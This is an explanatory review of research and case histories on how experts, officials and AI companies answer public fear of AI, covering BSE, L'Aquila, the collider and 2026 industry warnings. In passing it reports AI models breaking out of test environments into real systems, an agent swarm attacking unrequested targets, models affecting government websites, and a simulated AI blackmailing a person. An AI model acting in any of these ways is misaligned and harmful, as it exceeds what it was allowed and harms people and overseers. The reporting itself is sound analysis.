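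To check that reading could change anyone's mind in a single session, Hou and colleagues gave another group a "Doomsday" packet of articles about catastrophic risks. The 97 readers came to see AI's effect on society as less positive and lost confidence in safety testing. The data on AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times more probable if views had changed than if they had not, a ratio known as a Bayes factor. For safety testing the Bayes factor was 37, but the questions differed before and after the reading, which may account for part of that change. A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence for a change, not its size. The result on whether humans would lose control of AI was inconclusive, even though the articles were about catastrophe.

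An expert can therefore probably say that a model "wants" something without doing much harm in one conversation, and should take more care over the content than over this wording. Repeated exposure might have a larger effect. The experiment also didn't measure whether people believed that AI has feelings or intentions of its own, which is the misconception the student would be most likely to pick up.

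Frightening pictures may affect support for AI less than experts fear. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an older experiment, found that images of menacing film robots did not affect support, but a sentence or two of text did.

### Reassurance, facts and answers

No published study appears to have compared three responses to a person's worry about AI: blanket reassurance, general facts, and an answer to the specific worry they stated. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) used a similar design in education. A chatbot that addressed a person's own misconception about psychology reduced belief in it more than a textbook or a neutral conversation did.

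*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing general reassurance about AI. It surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a statement by a fictional politician who predicted new jobs and higher productivity and promised to promote AI. Others read a statement by one who predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers, or by one who combined both messages and called the future uncertain. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, from people who read no statement.

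| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses when giving reasons | Willing to sign a petition about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | no clear change |

The optimistic statement had small effects. Only people who had been pessimistic beforehand became less likely to want intervention or to mention job losses, while the drop in willingness to sign a petition came mainly from people who had held no clear view. None of the statements significantly changed how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs. About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining effect on policy views from any of the statements, including the pessimistic one. Critics of generic reassurance in medicine would predict this fading for the optimistic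 statement, but not necessarily for the pessimistic one.

Battiston and colleagues did not measure worry directly, and mentioning job losses is only a rough sign of it. The optimistic politician also gave reasons and made promises, rather than just saying "don't worry".

Optimism can also fail because listeners don't believe it. In its dial tests, Engagious tried a script full of promises about health, longer lives and food production, and the groups rejected many of them. They did not accept that AI would solve its own energy problem or be an endlessly patient tutor for children. The consultancy was comparing this script with one in favour of safety rules, and a writer who wanted the optimistic script to succeed might have made more modest claims.

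There also seems to be no published experiment on whether a safety statement from an AI company or a government makes people less afraid of AI. Researchers have instead tested how an AI company's openness affects outcomes such as trust in the company or readiness to use its products. A company might find it hard to reassure people. In a poll reported in Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 30% trusted the government more to judge whether a model was safe, 14% trusted Anthropic more, and 56% said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion.

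### What the experiments measure

Nearly all of these studies measure concern about AI, estimates of risk or support for a policy. A few only ask people whether they changed their minds. In a small pilot by Wilson, an advocate of AI safety, 79% of people said they were more concerned after about three minutes of reading. People who have just read a warning can easily guess which answer the author hopes for.

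Almost none of these experiments measured distress. The Oxford student came closest by asking readers what emotions they had felt, including fear, but used the answers to check the tone of the articles and explain people's views. *Learning to Prompt in the Classroom to Understand AI Limits* (2023) describes a pilot in which 20 people rated how far AI threatened things such as jobs. After a lesson on what chatbots could not do, their average score fell from 4.17 to 3.73. The researchers only compared the same people before and after the lesson, so the fall may have had other causes. Any comfort might not have lasted either, because later models can do much of what chatbots could not do in 2023.

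Measures of accuracy are nearly as rare. Battiston and colleagues asked factual questions and found that only 24% of people knew that chatbots work by prediction. But they asked before anyone read a statement, so the answers can't show whether the statements taught people anything. Hou and colleagues tested whether people had understood the articles, but only to exclude careless readers. Researchers can't check people's estimates of the chance of extinction against a known correct number, but they could test whether people know what experts disagree about, or can tell a simulated break-in from a real one.

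These experiments also don't measure trust in the speaker. *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) studied trust in AI among 1,491 Americans. Trust in the speaker is different, because a parent can trust the researcher who explains a chatbot while trusting the chatbot less than before.

### Informing someone without steering them

A person who wants to inform others can't choose a subject by what moves people most. Jobs may be the best theme for a petition, but the student asked about extinction, and a talk about employment wouldn't answer his question. Examples need the same care. The case of a teenager whom a chatbot encouraged towards suicide will hold a parent's attention, so an expert who mentions it should also say what is known about how common such cases are.

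Giving both sides does not guarantee a neutral effect. The balanced statement made people more likely to bring up job losses, probably because some of them had not been thinking about the subject. This isn't a reason to leave out the bad news, but an expert can't tell from a rise in worry that she has exaggerated, or from a fall that she has explained things well. She could ask the person what they now think will happen and why, and compare the answer with what she meant.

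Newcomers need particular care, because results from the Harvard audience suggest that they change their views the most and become more certain as they do. An expert talking to a newcomer could describe the strongest opposing view before giving her own estimate. She could also be honest that an hour's conversation is not much to base a firm opinion on.

The missing experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could ask several hundred worried people to describe their fear about AI, then randomly give each of them blanket reassurance, a page of general facts, an answer to their own fear, or an equally good answer to somebody else's. The last group matters most because comparing it with the third would separate the benefit of relevance from that of good writing. The researchers would measure concern, understanding, distress and trust, then measure them again a month later. They would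 need to include some well-founded fears so that a reply could not score well just by making everyone calmer.

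## Cases in which officials and companies answered public fear

There is no experiment on official safety statements, so the nearest evidence comes from cases in which officials, scientists and companies had to answer a frightened public. With mad cow disease and the L'Aquila earthquake, people in authority promised more safety than they had evidence for. The fears about the Large Hadron Collider and a 2012 doomsday were unfounded, and scientists explained why in detail. AI companies are harder to classify because some of their leaders have spent years telling the public to worry.

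### Mad cow disease

In December 1986, British government vets discovered a new, always fatal brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE). The public called it mad cow disease and feared catching it from beef. According to Lord Phillips's official *BSE Inquiry*, the government told people for the next ten years that there was no evidence the disease could pass to humans, that it was most unlikely to pose any risk to them, and that beef was safe to eat.

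The first claim describes what scientists had found so far, the second is an estimate, and the third sounds like a promise, which is how many people took it.

The estimate had some basis, because sheep had carried a similar disease, scrapie, for more than two centuries without any sign of harm to the people who ate them, and scientists expected BSE to behave similarly. In 1989, a working party led by the zoologist Richard Southwood concluded that a risk to humans was most unlikely, but warned that the implications would be extremely serious if this conclusion was wrong. The government banned the cattle tissues most likely to carry the disease, such as brain and spinal cord, from human food. Beef was therefore safe only if slaughterhouses removed those tissues properly, and some official statements left that condition out.

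According to the BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000), the government did not tell the people who had to carry out the precautions that BSE might be a risk to humans. Many of them believed there was no risk, and this affected how rigorously they applied the rules. A slaughterhouse worker who had heard on the news that BSE couldn't hurt anyone would have had little reason to be careful with a spinal cord. The government's omission therefore probably made beef less safe.

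In 1990, a Siamese cat died of a disease similar to BSE, which suggested that BSE could spread to other species. The chief medical officer, Sir Donald Acheson, told the public that beef was safe to eat, and the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger on camera. WSWS (1998), a socialist news site, reports that Acheson later told the inquiry he had been under pressure to call beef safe, and had learned only years afterwards that some people take "safe" to mean zero risk. His successor, Sir Kenneth Calman, said the cat's death had strengthened his view that people might catch BSE, but he still endorsed Acheson's statement. Calman told the inquiry that by "safe" he had meant free from unacceptable risk. FWi's *Safe beef 'did not mean zero risk'* (1998) reports that he compared this to calling someone a safe driver, which doesn't mean the person will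 never have an accident.

Calman's definition is reasonable, but he gave it more than two years too late. On 20 March 1996, the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that BSE had probably passed to humans. By the time the inquiry reported, more than 80 people, most of them young, had died or were dying of the human form of the disease. The total in Britain reached 178.

Phillips's report does not accuse the government of lying. It says that ministers and officials believed the risk was remote, took sensible precautions and did not hide the growing scientific knowledge, but failed to tell the public that human infection had come to look more likely. They were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction, and the report calls their campaign of reassurance a mistake. In a later Commons debate (Hansard, 2001), a speaker quoted Phillips's verdict that the object of the policy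 "was sedation". The Independent's *Portrait of a nation fed a diet of reassurances* describes the finding that officials did not trust the public to stay calm. Phillips's report also advises scientific committees not to water down risk assessments for fear of causing alarm. The Independent notes that this had happened repeatedly.

In 1996 the public was angry about the earlier reassurances as well as the deaths. The BSE Inquiry says people had been given the impression that BSE could not infect them, and that this contributed significantly to their feeling of betrayal. This is the loss of credibility that Sandman warns about. Officials could have said in 1990 that they thought infection was unlikely but could not rule it out, that they had banned the riskiest parts of the animal, and that inspectors were checking the slaughterhouses. That answer would have worried some people, but the government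 would not have had to retract it.

### The L'Aquila earthquake

Through the winter of 2008 and 2009, small tremors shook the town of L'Aquila in central Italy, and residents feared a large earthquake was coming. A local technician was also predicting earthquakes from radon measurements. The head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, Guido Bertolaso, sent a group of experts, the Major Risks Commission, to meet in the town on 31 March. In a phone call that investigators recorded, he described the meeting as a media operation to calm people.

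His deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, gave a television interview on the day of the meeting. He said scientists had told him there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy, and he agreed when the interviewer suggested that people should relax with a glass of wine. This reasoning was wrong, because small tremors release far too little energy to prevent a large earthquake, and a run of them slightly raises the chance of one, although the chance stays low. According to the minutes of the meeting, the experts thought a large earthquake was unlikely but said they could not exclude it.

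On 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. Many local families had traditionally spent the night outdoors after a strong tremor. According to Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal*, prosecutors said that De Bernardinis's reassurance had persuaded residents to sleep inside that night. The case covered 29 of the deaths, according to Eos.

In October 2012, a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each of them to six years in prison. Physics World reports that the judge, Marco Billi, wrote 943 pages explaining his decision and blamed the defendants for taking part "uncritically" in Bertolaso's media operation. In November 2014, an appeal court cleared the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Mackinnon (2014) reports that the court suspended the reduced sentence. Italy's highest court,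 the Court of Cassation, ended the case on 20 November 2015. INGV, the national geophysics institute, says in *Verdict of the Supreme Court* that the court definitively cleared the six scientists. The court also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

The defendants were charged with assessing the risk inadequately and falsely reassuring the town. The conviction that was upheld was of the official who had said there was no danger. People often misdescribe the case as a trial of scientists for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do, and Mackinnon's own report opens that way.

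De Bernardinis gave a reason for his reassurance, so it was specific, like the three-week promise to the Cumbrian farmers. That made it more harmful, because a false explanation can convince people who would have ignored a general "don't worry". He also gave an answer on whether a large earthquake was coming, which nobody could know. To decide where to sleep, the residents needed to know which buildings were likely to collapse, and that a night in the car was a small inconvenience worth accepting even if a disaster was unlikely.

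### The Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, smashes protons together at very high energies. Before CERN, the European physics laboratory, switched it on in September 2008, some people feared that it would destroy the Earth. They thought the collisions might, for example, create a tiny black hole that would swallow the planet, or a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself.

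In 2008, five physicists updated CERN's 2003 safety study in the *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*. They addressed each feared disaster separately, but their main argument applied to all of them. Cosmic rays, particles from space, have been striking the Earth for billions of years, many with more energy than the collider can produce. The physicists calculated that these collisions had already amounted to the equivalent of about a hundred thousand complete collider programmes on Earth without destroying it.

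Critics found a gap in this argument. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is nearly at rest, so anything the collision creates keeps moving at close to the speed of light and would pass straight through the Earth. The collider's two beams meet head-on, so they could create a black hole that moves slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered this objection in a 2008 paper. According to established theory, such a black hole would evaporate at once, but they assumed for the sake of argument that it would not. White dwarfs and neutron stars are so dense that they would stop even a fast-moving black hole. If such black holes could form and grow quickly enough to threaten the Earth, they would have destroyed old stars that astronomers can still see.

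This is good specific reassurance because it names the feared event, explains why it won't happen, and addresses the strongest objection. Other critics accepted the physics but questioned how the experts argued from it. In *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes*, Adrian Kent examined the safety case for an earlier American collider. Some physicists had offered reassurance that the chance of it destroying the Earth was at most one in 50 million. Kent pointed out that, with six billion people alive, this limit allows an expected toll of up to 120 deaths, which no laboratory would normally accept. The physicists had other reasons to think the risk was zero, but the limit was not reassuring enough by itself.

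Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg raised a more general problem in *Probing the Improbable*, published in 2010. An argument that puts a risk at one in a billion gives the risk only if the argument is sound. The full calculation is:

P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument contains a serious mistake, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is one in 10,000. The second part of the sum is then one in 10 million, a hundred times the risk that the argument itself gives. These numbers are only an illustration, and the three did not conclude that the collider was dangerous. They showed that once an expert's estimate is very small, the chance that the expert has made a mistake matters more than further decimal places. Several independent arguments help, because they would all have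 to fail.

CERN's chief scientific officer, Jos Engelen, told the New Yorker in 2007 that its staff had instructions to say that the probability of destroying the world was zero, not very small. Physicists tend to say "very small" about anything their theories don't strictly forbid, and a worried listener takes that to mean it could happen. The British government had the same problem with wording, but CERN had much better evidence that listeners would be right to conclude there was no risk.

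Law professor Eric Johnson objected that most of the people who vouched for the collider's safety worked for CERN or had close ties to it. CERN had asked a panel of outside physicists to check the 2008 review, but physicists in their field also wanted the collider to run. Courts in the United States and Europe refused to stop it. The collider has produced high-energy collisions since 2010 without incident, but a risk of one in 10 million would probably have produced the same record.

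### The end of the world in 2012

Many people expected the world to end on 21 December 2012, an idea that a Hollywood disaster film had spread in 2009. In an Ipsos poll of 21 countries in spring 2012, one person in ten thought the Mayan calendar might mean the world would end that year, and 8% had felt anxious about it. David Morrison, an astronomer who answered questions from the public for NASA, received thousands of messages. He said that children and teenagers, some as young as 11, wrote to him at least once a week to say that they felt ill with fear or were thinking of suicide.

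The messages described several different disasters, and NASA published a list of questions with a separate answer to each. Some people believed that the Mayan calendar ended that day. NASA compared this to a kitchen calendar, which runs out on 31 December and starts again the next day. Others had read that a hidden planet called Nibiru would hit the Earth. NASA replied that astronomers would have been tracking such an object for at least ten years, and that it would already be visible without a telescope. NASA also answered questions about planets lining up, the Earth's magnetic poles swapping places, and storms on the Sun.

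Some of the letter-writers thought NASA was covering up the planet. More astronomy from NASA would not have convinced them, just as more information about isotopes would not have convinced the Cumbrian farmers. Morrison pointed out that NASA doesn't control the world's many amateur and foreign astronomers, so somebody would have to keep all of them quiet too. People could check with an astronomy club or look up at the sky.

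NASA was confident enough to release a video called *Why the World Didn't End Yesterday* about ten days early. But nobody measured whether its answers calmed the people who had written in. They feared the world would end on 21 December 2012, so most of them would have stopped being afraid the next day even if NASA had said nothing.

NASA and CERN could be so definite because they had direct evidence that the feared event would not happen. CERN, for example, could point to the old stars that Giddings and Mangano cited, and to natural collisions equivalent to running its experiment a hundred thousand times. A researcher answering the student has no comparable evidence about superintelligent AI.

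### AI companies' warnings, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. The statement gave no probability, date or mechanism, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it, but worried readers had to imagine the details.

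Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay in January that Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, calls a must-read, though more for its remedies than its warnings. In the summer, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. At about the same time, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems.

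Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. That statement is about what other people believe is possible, but readers can easily repeat it as a prediction that everyone will die by 2030, which is much closer to the claim that Hamiel called preposterous.

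Neither company immediately replied to the Associated Press, but some Anthropic employees replied in public. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, said Coxon was right and the company had no plan yet. According to Fortune (2026), Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the account "broadly accurate". Fortune also reports that within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty. Two days after the resignation, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the AI companies as panicking too, partly because they feared the public disliked AI.

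That weekend, Amodei published his reply, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argues that companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. His first reason is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His second is the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He accepts that nobody was hurt and that the damage was minimal, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

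His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this immediately, whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development. Third, governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. He says that pacing development does not mean halting it.

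Amodei's essay gave readers far more to evaluate than the 2023 statement had, including whether progress has sped up and whether 6 to 12 months is plausible. It addresses the student's fear more directly than the parent's or the translator's, although it lists economic disruption among the risks.

Even a long and careful message can change on its way to the public. In *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety*, published in the magazine Noema, Gardels (2026) writes that Amodei had acknowledged that humans are losing control of the latest models. In the passage Gardels quotes as evidence, Amodei says only that something could outrun people's control if left unchecked. Gardels also joins two separate sentences, so that what Amodei wrote about recursive self-improvement, that it "must be pursued very carefully, if at all", seems to apply to all improvement in AI. Someone who read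 only the Noema essay could therefore come away with a fear that the original doesn't support, and no one would find that out without asking where the fear came from.

Anthropic's own wording may have added to the confusion. Six days after the essay, the company announced that it was bringing in outside evaluators to test its models and safeguards. Parra-Orlandoni (2026), in *On Danger, Risk, and the Space Between*, points out that the essay referred to catastrophic damage, while the announcement treated AI as something to assess and manage. She thinks the debate stalls partly because one side talks about danger while the other is thinking about risk. A frightened reader may find the calm announcement evasive, and an engineer may find the essay hysterical, although both describe the same policy.

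### Whether admitting danger makes people more afraid

The headline of Gardels's essay says that it does, presumably because people can dismiss warnings about a product as exaggeration when only outsiders give them, but not when its maker does. Amodei's essay also told people who had never thought about swarms of agents that such swarms exist.

Some weeks before Coxon resigned, Gioino (2026) made a similar argument in Fortune, in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*. She believes Amodei keeps reminding people of danger by talking about safety, which airlines learned to avoid. By the 1930s, unwritten rules kept mountains, night flights, large bodies of water and maintenance work out of their advertisements, because each might make people think of a crash. In the 1980s, Pan Am broke the taboo and advertised its security during a wave of threats.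 In December 1988, a bomb destroyed one of its planes over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people.

The history shows what airlines believed about their passengers, but not whether the silence made anyone less afraid. Pan Am is also an odd example of the harm done by admitting danger, since the airline was insisting that it was safe. Its case is closer to that of British beef. Airlines can reasonably leave safety out of their advertisements because regulators inspect the planes and investigators publish the causes of crashes. AI has much less inspection and public investigation, so if AI companies said nothing, the public would lose one of its main sources of information about the risk.

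Amodei had already rejected this kind of criticism. In an August post on X, which Gioino describes, he blamed the public's negative view of AI on the industry's failure so far to deliver enough of its promised benefits, such as cures for diseases. He denied that it came from what he or other company heads had said about risk. He offers no way to test this explanation, which is convenient for someone who has published so many warnings.

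The experiments support a modest version of the Noema and Fortune view. Headlines about extinction raised people's estimates of catastrophic risk in Hoes and Gilardi's studies, and admitting uncertainty made people slightly more worried about COVID-19 in Han's research. Amodei's essay probably frightened some of its readers, but whether that counts against it depends on whether the danger is real. Reassuring people can also do harm that appears only later. British ministers kept people calmer about beef for years, then lost public trust in 1996 when they announced a probable link between BSE and a fatal human disease.

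In the Semafor article *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, Albergotti (2026) makes a different objection, arguing that people who blindly believe AI could kill everyone will miss real risks, such as the damage it may do to the economy and society as it changes how people work and communicate. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that individual readers are distracted in this way. But Albergotti could still be right about legislatures, which can debate only a limited number of bills. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, described members of Congress who wanted urgent action on the warnings. It is unclear whether the same members would also find time for the concerns of a translator worried about her job.

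### Whether anyone believes the companies

Other critics focus more on why a company would issue a warning than on how it makes people feel. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story the industry itself has imposed. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggest that the call for a slowdown may have had more to do with money than with safety, since OpenAI and Anthropic were spending so much of their investors' cash.

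People usually give more weight to a statement that goes against the speaker's interests. A chemical company that says its plant is dangerous is more believable than one that says its plant is safe. Warnings from an AI company are harder to judge by this standard. They might put off customers and invite regulation, or they might impress investors, as Hamiel suspects. A slowdown that covers every company would also protect whichever one is ahead. The argument that warnings serve the company's interests is weaker in the case of Coxon, who had left the company he was criticising and said his warning was not a "marketing stunt".

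In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself. He agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. His criticism holds even if Amodei is completely sincere, so someone who shares it needs to know who could overrule Anthropic rather than hear that the company takes safety seriously.

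Colvin (2026) reports in *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* that President Trump called warnings about AI a "HOAX" and said that he was "the only control or 'guardrails' that AI needs". This is blanket reassurance. His opponents responded with promises of action. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight and "kill switches". Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said that a capable president would "secure and reassure" Americans, and listed measures, starting with sending inspectors into the AI companies. Those measures would at least produce some evidence to support later reassurance.

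### Criticism from both parties

By late October, politicians in both parties had lost patience with the companies. In *Washington's message to AI execs*, Curi (2026) reports for Axios that even officials who favour AI wished its executives would stop talking and build their products safely. They complained that executives switch between promising prosperity and warning of doom, sometimes in the same public appearance. The politicians she quotes have different concerns, though they sound alike. The last column of the table lists a possible answer to each concern.

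| Critic | Complaint | What might answer it |
|---|---|---|
| John Curtis, Republican senator | the industry is out of touch and can't explain what AI is good for | benefits that his voters would recognise |
| Bernie Moreno, Republican senator | Amodei's comments cause panic | the evidence behind the warnings |
| Ro Khanna, Democratic representative | billionaires are deciding which harms everyone else should accept | an outside body with the power to refuse |
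| Chris Murphy, Democratic senator | the industry spends money on politics while AI threatens jobs | limits on that spending and protection for workers |

If Amodei stopped giving warnings, Moreno might be satisfied, but Khanna and Murphy would have no reason to be. Both Democrats also stood to gain from the dispute, and Murphy said openly that his party should make an issue of the industry's political money.

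In the same weeks, officials complained that Anthropic had said too little. Amodei attended a meeting with Trump in late September but did not mention safety incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told officials about them on Thursday 8 October and published a blog post the next evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete. That order is defensible, but the public learned about the incidents on a Friday night, just after reading thousands of words from the company about hypothetical swarms.

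Amodei's next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), was partly meant to reassure. He says the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train and test their models and on whether anyone makes them hold a model back. He therefore rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds, and he thinks people can make the risk very small with the right choices. He proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the most advanced AI.

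This plan answers people who believe nothing can be done, much as Johnson and Verdicchio answer them. It does less to answer the student. Amodei calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. The student would have to trust the company to notice the danger and say so. The embedded evaluators are the part of the plan that would let someone else check.

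### What polls before and after can show

Surveys don't show an obvious jump in anxiety about AI in September 2026, though one might be expected if admitting danger raises anxiety. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, report that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post and rose further when company heads called for a slowdown, but attention is not the same as fear. The share of Americans who said AI was moving too fast was almost the same in Pew's February survey as in the Associated Press poll that came out in October.

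The warnings may still have had an effect. The two polls used different wording, and if each pollster had questioned a random sample of 1,000 people, chance alone could produce a gap of about four percentage points in either direction, enough to hide a real change of that size. An average can also stay the same while some people become more worried and others less. Judging by the party figures from June and October, Republicans may have become calmer and Democrats more worried, but those figures also came from different pollsters.

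Even a clear jump would not show what had caused it. Within a few weeks, Americans heard about Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay, Trump's dismissal of both, and the hacks that had prompted the warnings. A person who became more anxious in September may have been reacting only to the hacks. Public fear can also lead companies to make such statements, because they have more reason to address it when it is already high. Gioino cites a Gallup survey from before the resignation in which trust in businesses' use of AI had fallen after two years of gains. To separate these causes, a pollster would need to have asked the same question before and after the admission, and to compare people who heard it with similar people who heard only about the hacks.

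The older cases are no better as evidence of cause and effect, because nobody can know what would have happened if the health department had been franker in 1990 or if NASA had not published its web page in 2012. People also remember cases because of how they ended. Swarms of small tremors usually die away without a disaster. If this one had, hardly anyone outside L'Aquila would know what De Bernardinis said on television, but his statement would have been just as wrong. It is fairer to judge an official by the evidence available at the time, and by that standard his claim about the tremors releasing energy was already wrong when he made it, six days before the earthquake.

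## Published guidance and a worked conversation

The people who respond to fears about AI are often friends, parents, teachers or colleagues without institutional support. They can use advice published by campaigners, researchers and therapists, but hardly anyone has tested whether it helps with fear of AI.

### Advice for talking about AI risk

The Center for AI Safety wrote its guide for people who are concerned about AI and want others to share their concern. The guide tells readers to listen first, partly because other people's worries "may provide natural entry points to sharing your perspective". It treats worries about jobs and bias as such entry points, and adds that worries about misinformation may stem from distrust of information from AI.

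The Center cites no studies for these readings, and they will often be wrong. Someone who has seen a fake video of a politician may distrust the person who made it and have no opinion about chatbots.

A clinician listens for a different purpose. A physiotherapist asks about a sore knee to learn about the knee, not to steer the conversation to heart disease. A campaigner who follows the guide with the translator could start with her rates of pay and end with humanity losing control of AI, leaving the translator with a second worry and no answer to the first.

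The guide warns that people shut down when someone treats them as a "potential convert", and it tells readers to admit uncertainty and avoid scaremongering. But some of its facts need checking before anyone repeats them. It lists AIs blackmailing people among "real incidents", though the best-known case happened in a simulation where Anthropic's researchers had invented the company and the victim. It also cites the US AI Safety Institute as a reason for hope, but the government renamed the institute in 2025.

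A shorter version, the Center for AI Safety's *How to Talk About AI Safety*, recommends "reassurance paired with concrete action" to make the topic feel solvable. Experts disagree about whether the problem is solvable, so a speaker who makes it feel solvable may be going beyond the evidence.

Older advice comes from the FrameWorks Institute, a US non-profit that studies how to present social issues. *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (Conklin, L'Hôte and colleagues, 2021) draws on two-hour interviews with 25 members of the American public and on interviews with 11 researchers and advocates. The interviews took place more than a year before ChatGPT came out and covered predictive algorithms in policing, child welfare and health care.

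The people they interviewed were less worried than the advocates wanted them to be. Many saw surveillance as a good way to catch criminals, attributed AI's errors to "glitches", and thought of an algorithm as a kind of fortune teller. The brief therefore also aims to raise concern about bias.

Much of its advice would still help someone answering a frightened person. It tells speakers to say what they mean by "AI", to compare an algorithm's predictions to a weather forecast, and to use words such as "could" and "if". It also advises them to explain how a proposed solution would work, so that listeners don't conclude that nothing can be done. The advice to stress that humans are always centrally involved in AI is weaker now that companies sell systems that work alone for long stretches. Conklin and colleagues say their recommendations need further research.

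### What therapists told reporters in 2026

In October, Coleman quoted the therapist Mark Wilkes on "techistential dread", the vertigo of wondering whether a new advance will help people or harm them. Other clinicians describe more personal worries. A therapist writing in MindSite News' *What Was I Made For?* (2026) thinks people fear that AI will take enough of their work to make them feel marginal, even if they keep their jobs. The therapist sees this fear come out as irritability or a sense of being left behind. The psychologist Elaine Ryan often hears people ask "Where do I fit now?", according to Futurism's *People Being Replaced by AI Are Suffering a Deep Sense of Worthlessness*. These clinicians' impressions are based on people who sought help or wrote to a psychologist, so they don't show how common such feelings are.

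The most practical advice came in September from Thriveworks, a US therapy company. Jami Dumler, a clinical social worker there, suggests that anxious people first write down everything they feel about AI, without worrying about full sentences. This is a way for them to identify their own concern. They then look for absolute words such as "never", predictions stated as facts, and the assumption that only one outcome is possible. "AI will kill us all in two years" and "everything will be fine" both state a prediction as a fact and allow only one outcome.

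In Dumler's last exercise, the person draws a circle for each worry, then writes what they can control inside it and what they can't control outside it. For example, they can't stop alarming headlines, but they can turn off notifications.

The exercises resemble cognitive behavioural therapy, which has good evidence as a treatment for anxiety in general. For fear of AI, the therapists rely on their clinical experience. The article also mentions a study of more than 20,000 adults in which heavier users of AI had more symptoms of depression and anxiety, but that finding is about using AI, not fearing it.

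Softening a frightening thought can also make it less accurate. Dumler suggests replacing "I'll never find a job again" with "the future of my industry is uncertain". That may suit someone who still has work, but it may be too mild for the translator, who has had none for three months. A therapist who knows little about translation can't easily tell whether it is too mild.

### Talking with children

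There seems to be little published advice for parents whose children are afraid of what AI will do. *AI and Existential Dread* (Edgington and Nelson, 2026) calls such dread a rising concern in pediatric psychology. Thriveworks advises parents to limit AI at home and perhaps start a family book club, which would not help a child who has heard that everyone is going to die.

The American Academy of Pediatrics' advice about other frightening news is more useful. It tells parents to begin by finding out what the child has already heard. A seven-year-old who asks about killer robots may only want to know whether one could get into the house, and a parent can truthfully say no. Explaining everything experts believe would give the child several new things to fear.

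A fifteen-year-old needs a fuller answer, because they will stop believing a false promise when they watch the next video. A parent could say that some experts are seriously worried, others disagree, and nobody knows for certain. It may help to watch the video together. This advice is common sense carried over from other subjects, and nobody appears to have tested it on fears about AI.

### Rules for chatbots

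Some teenagers will ask a chatbot instead. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told its assistant to be "rationally optimistic", meaning hopeful without sugar-coating. OpenAI also told it to say when it was uncertain, including about the future, to consider how its replies might affect people emotionally, and to correct a user's false beliefs gently without pressing the point. In one example, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the assistant replies that scientists disagree but that it isn't there to persuade the user.

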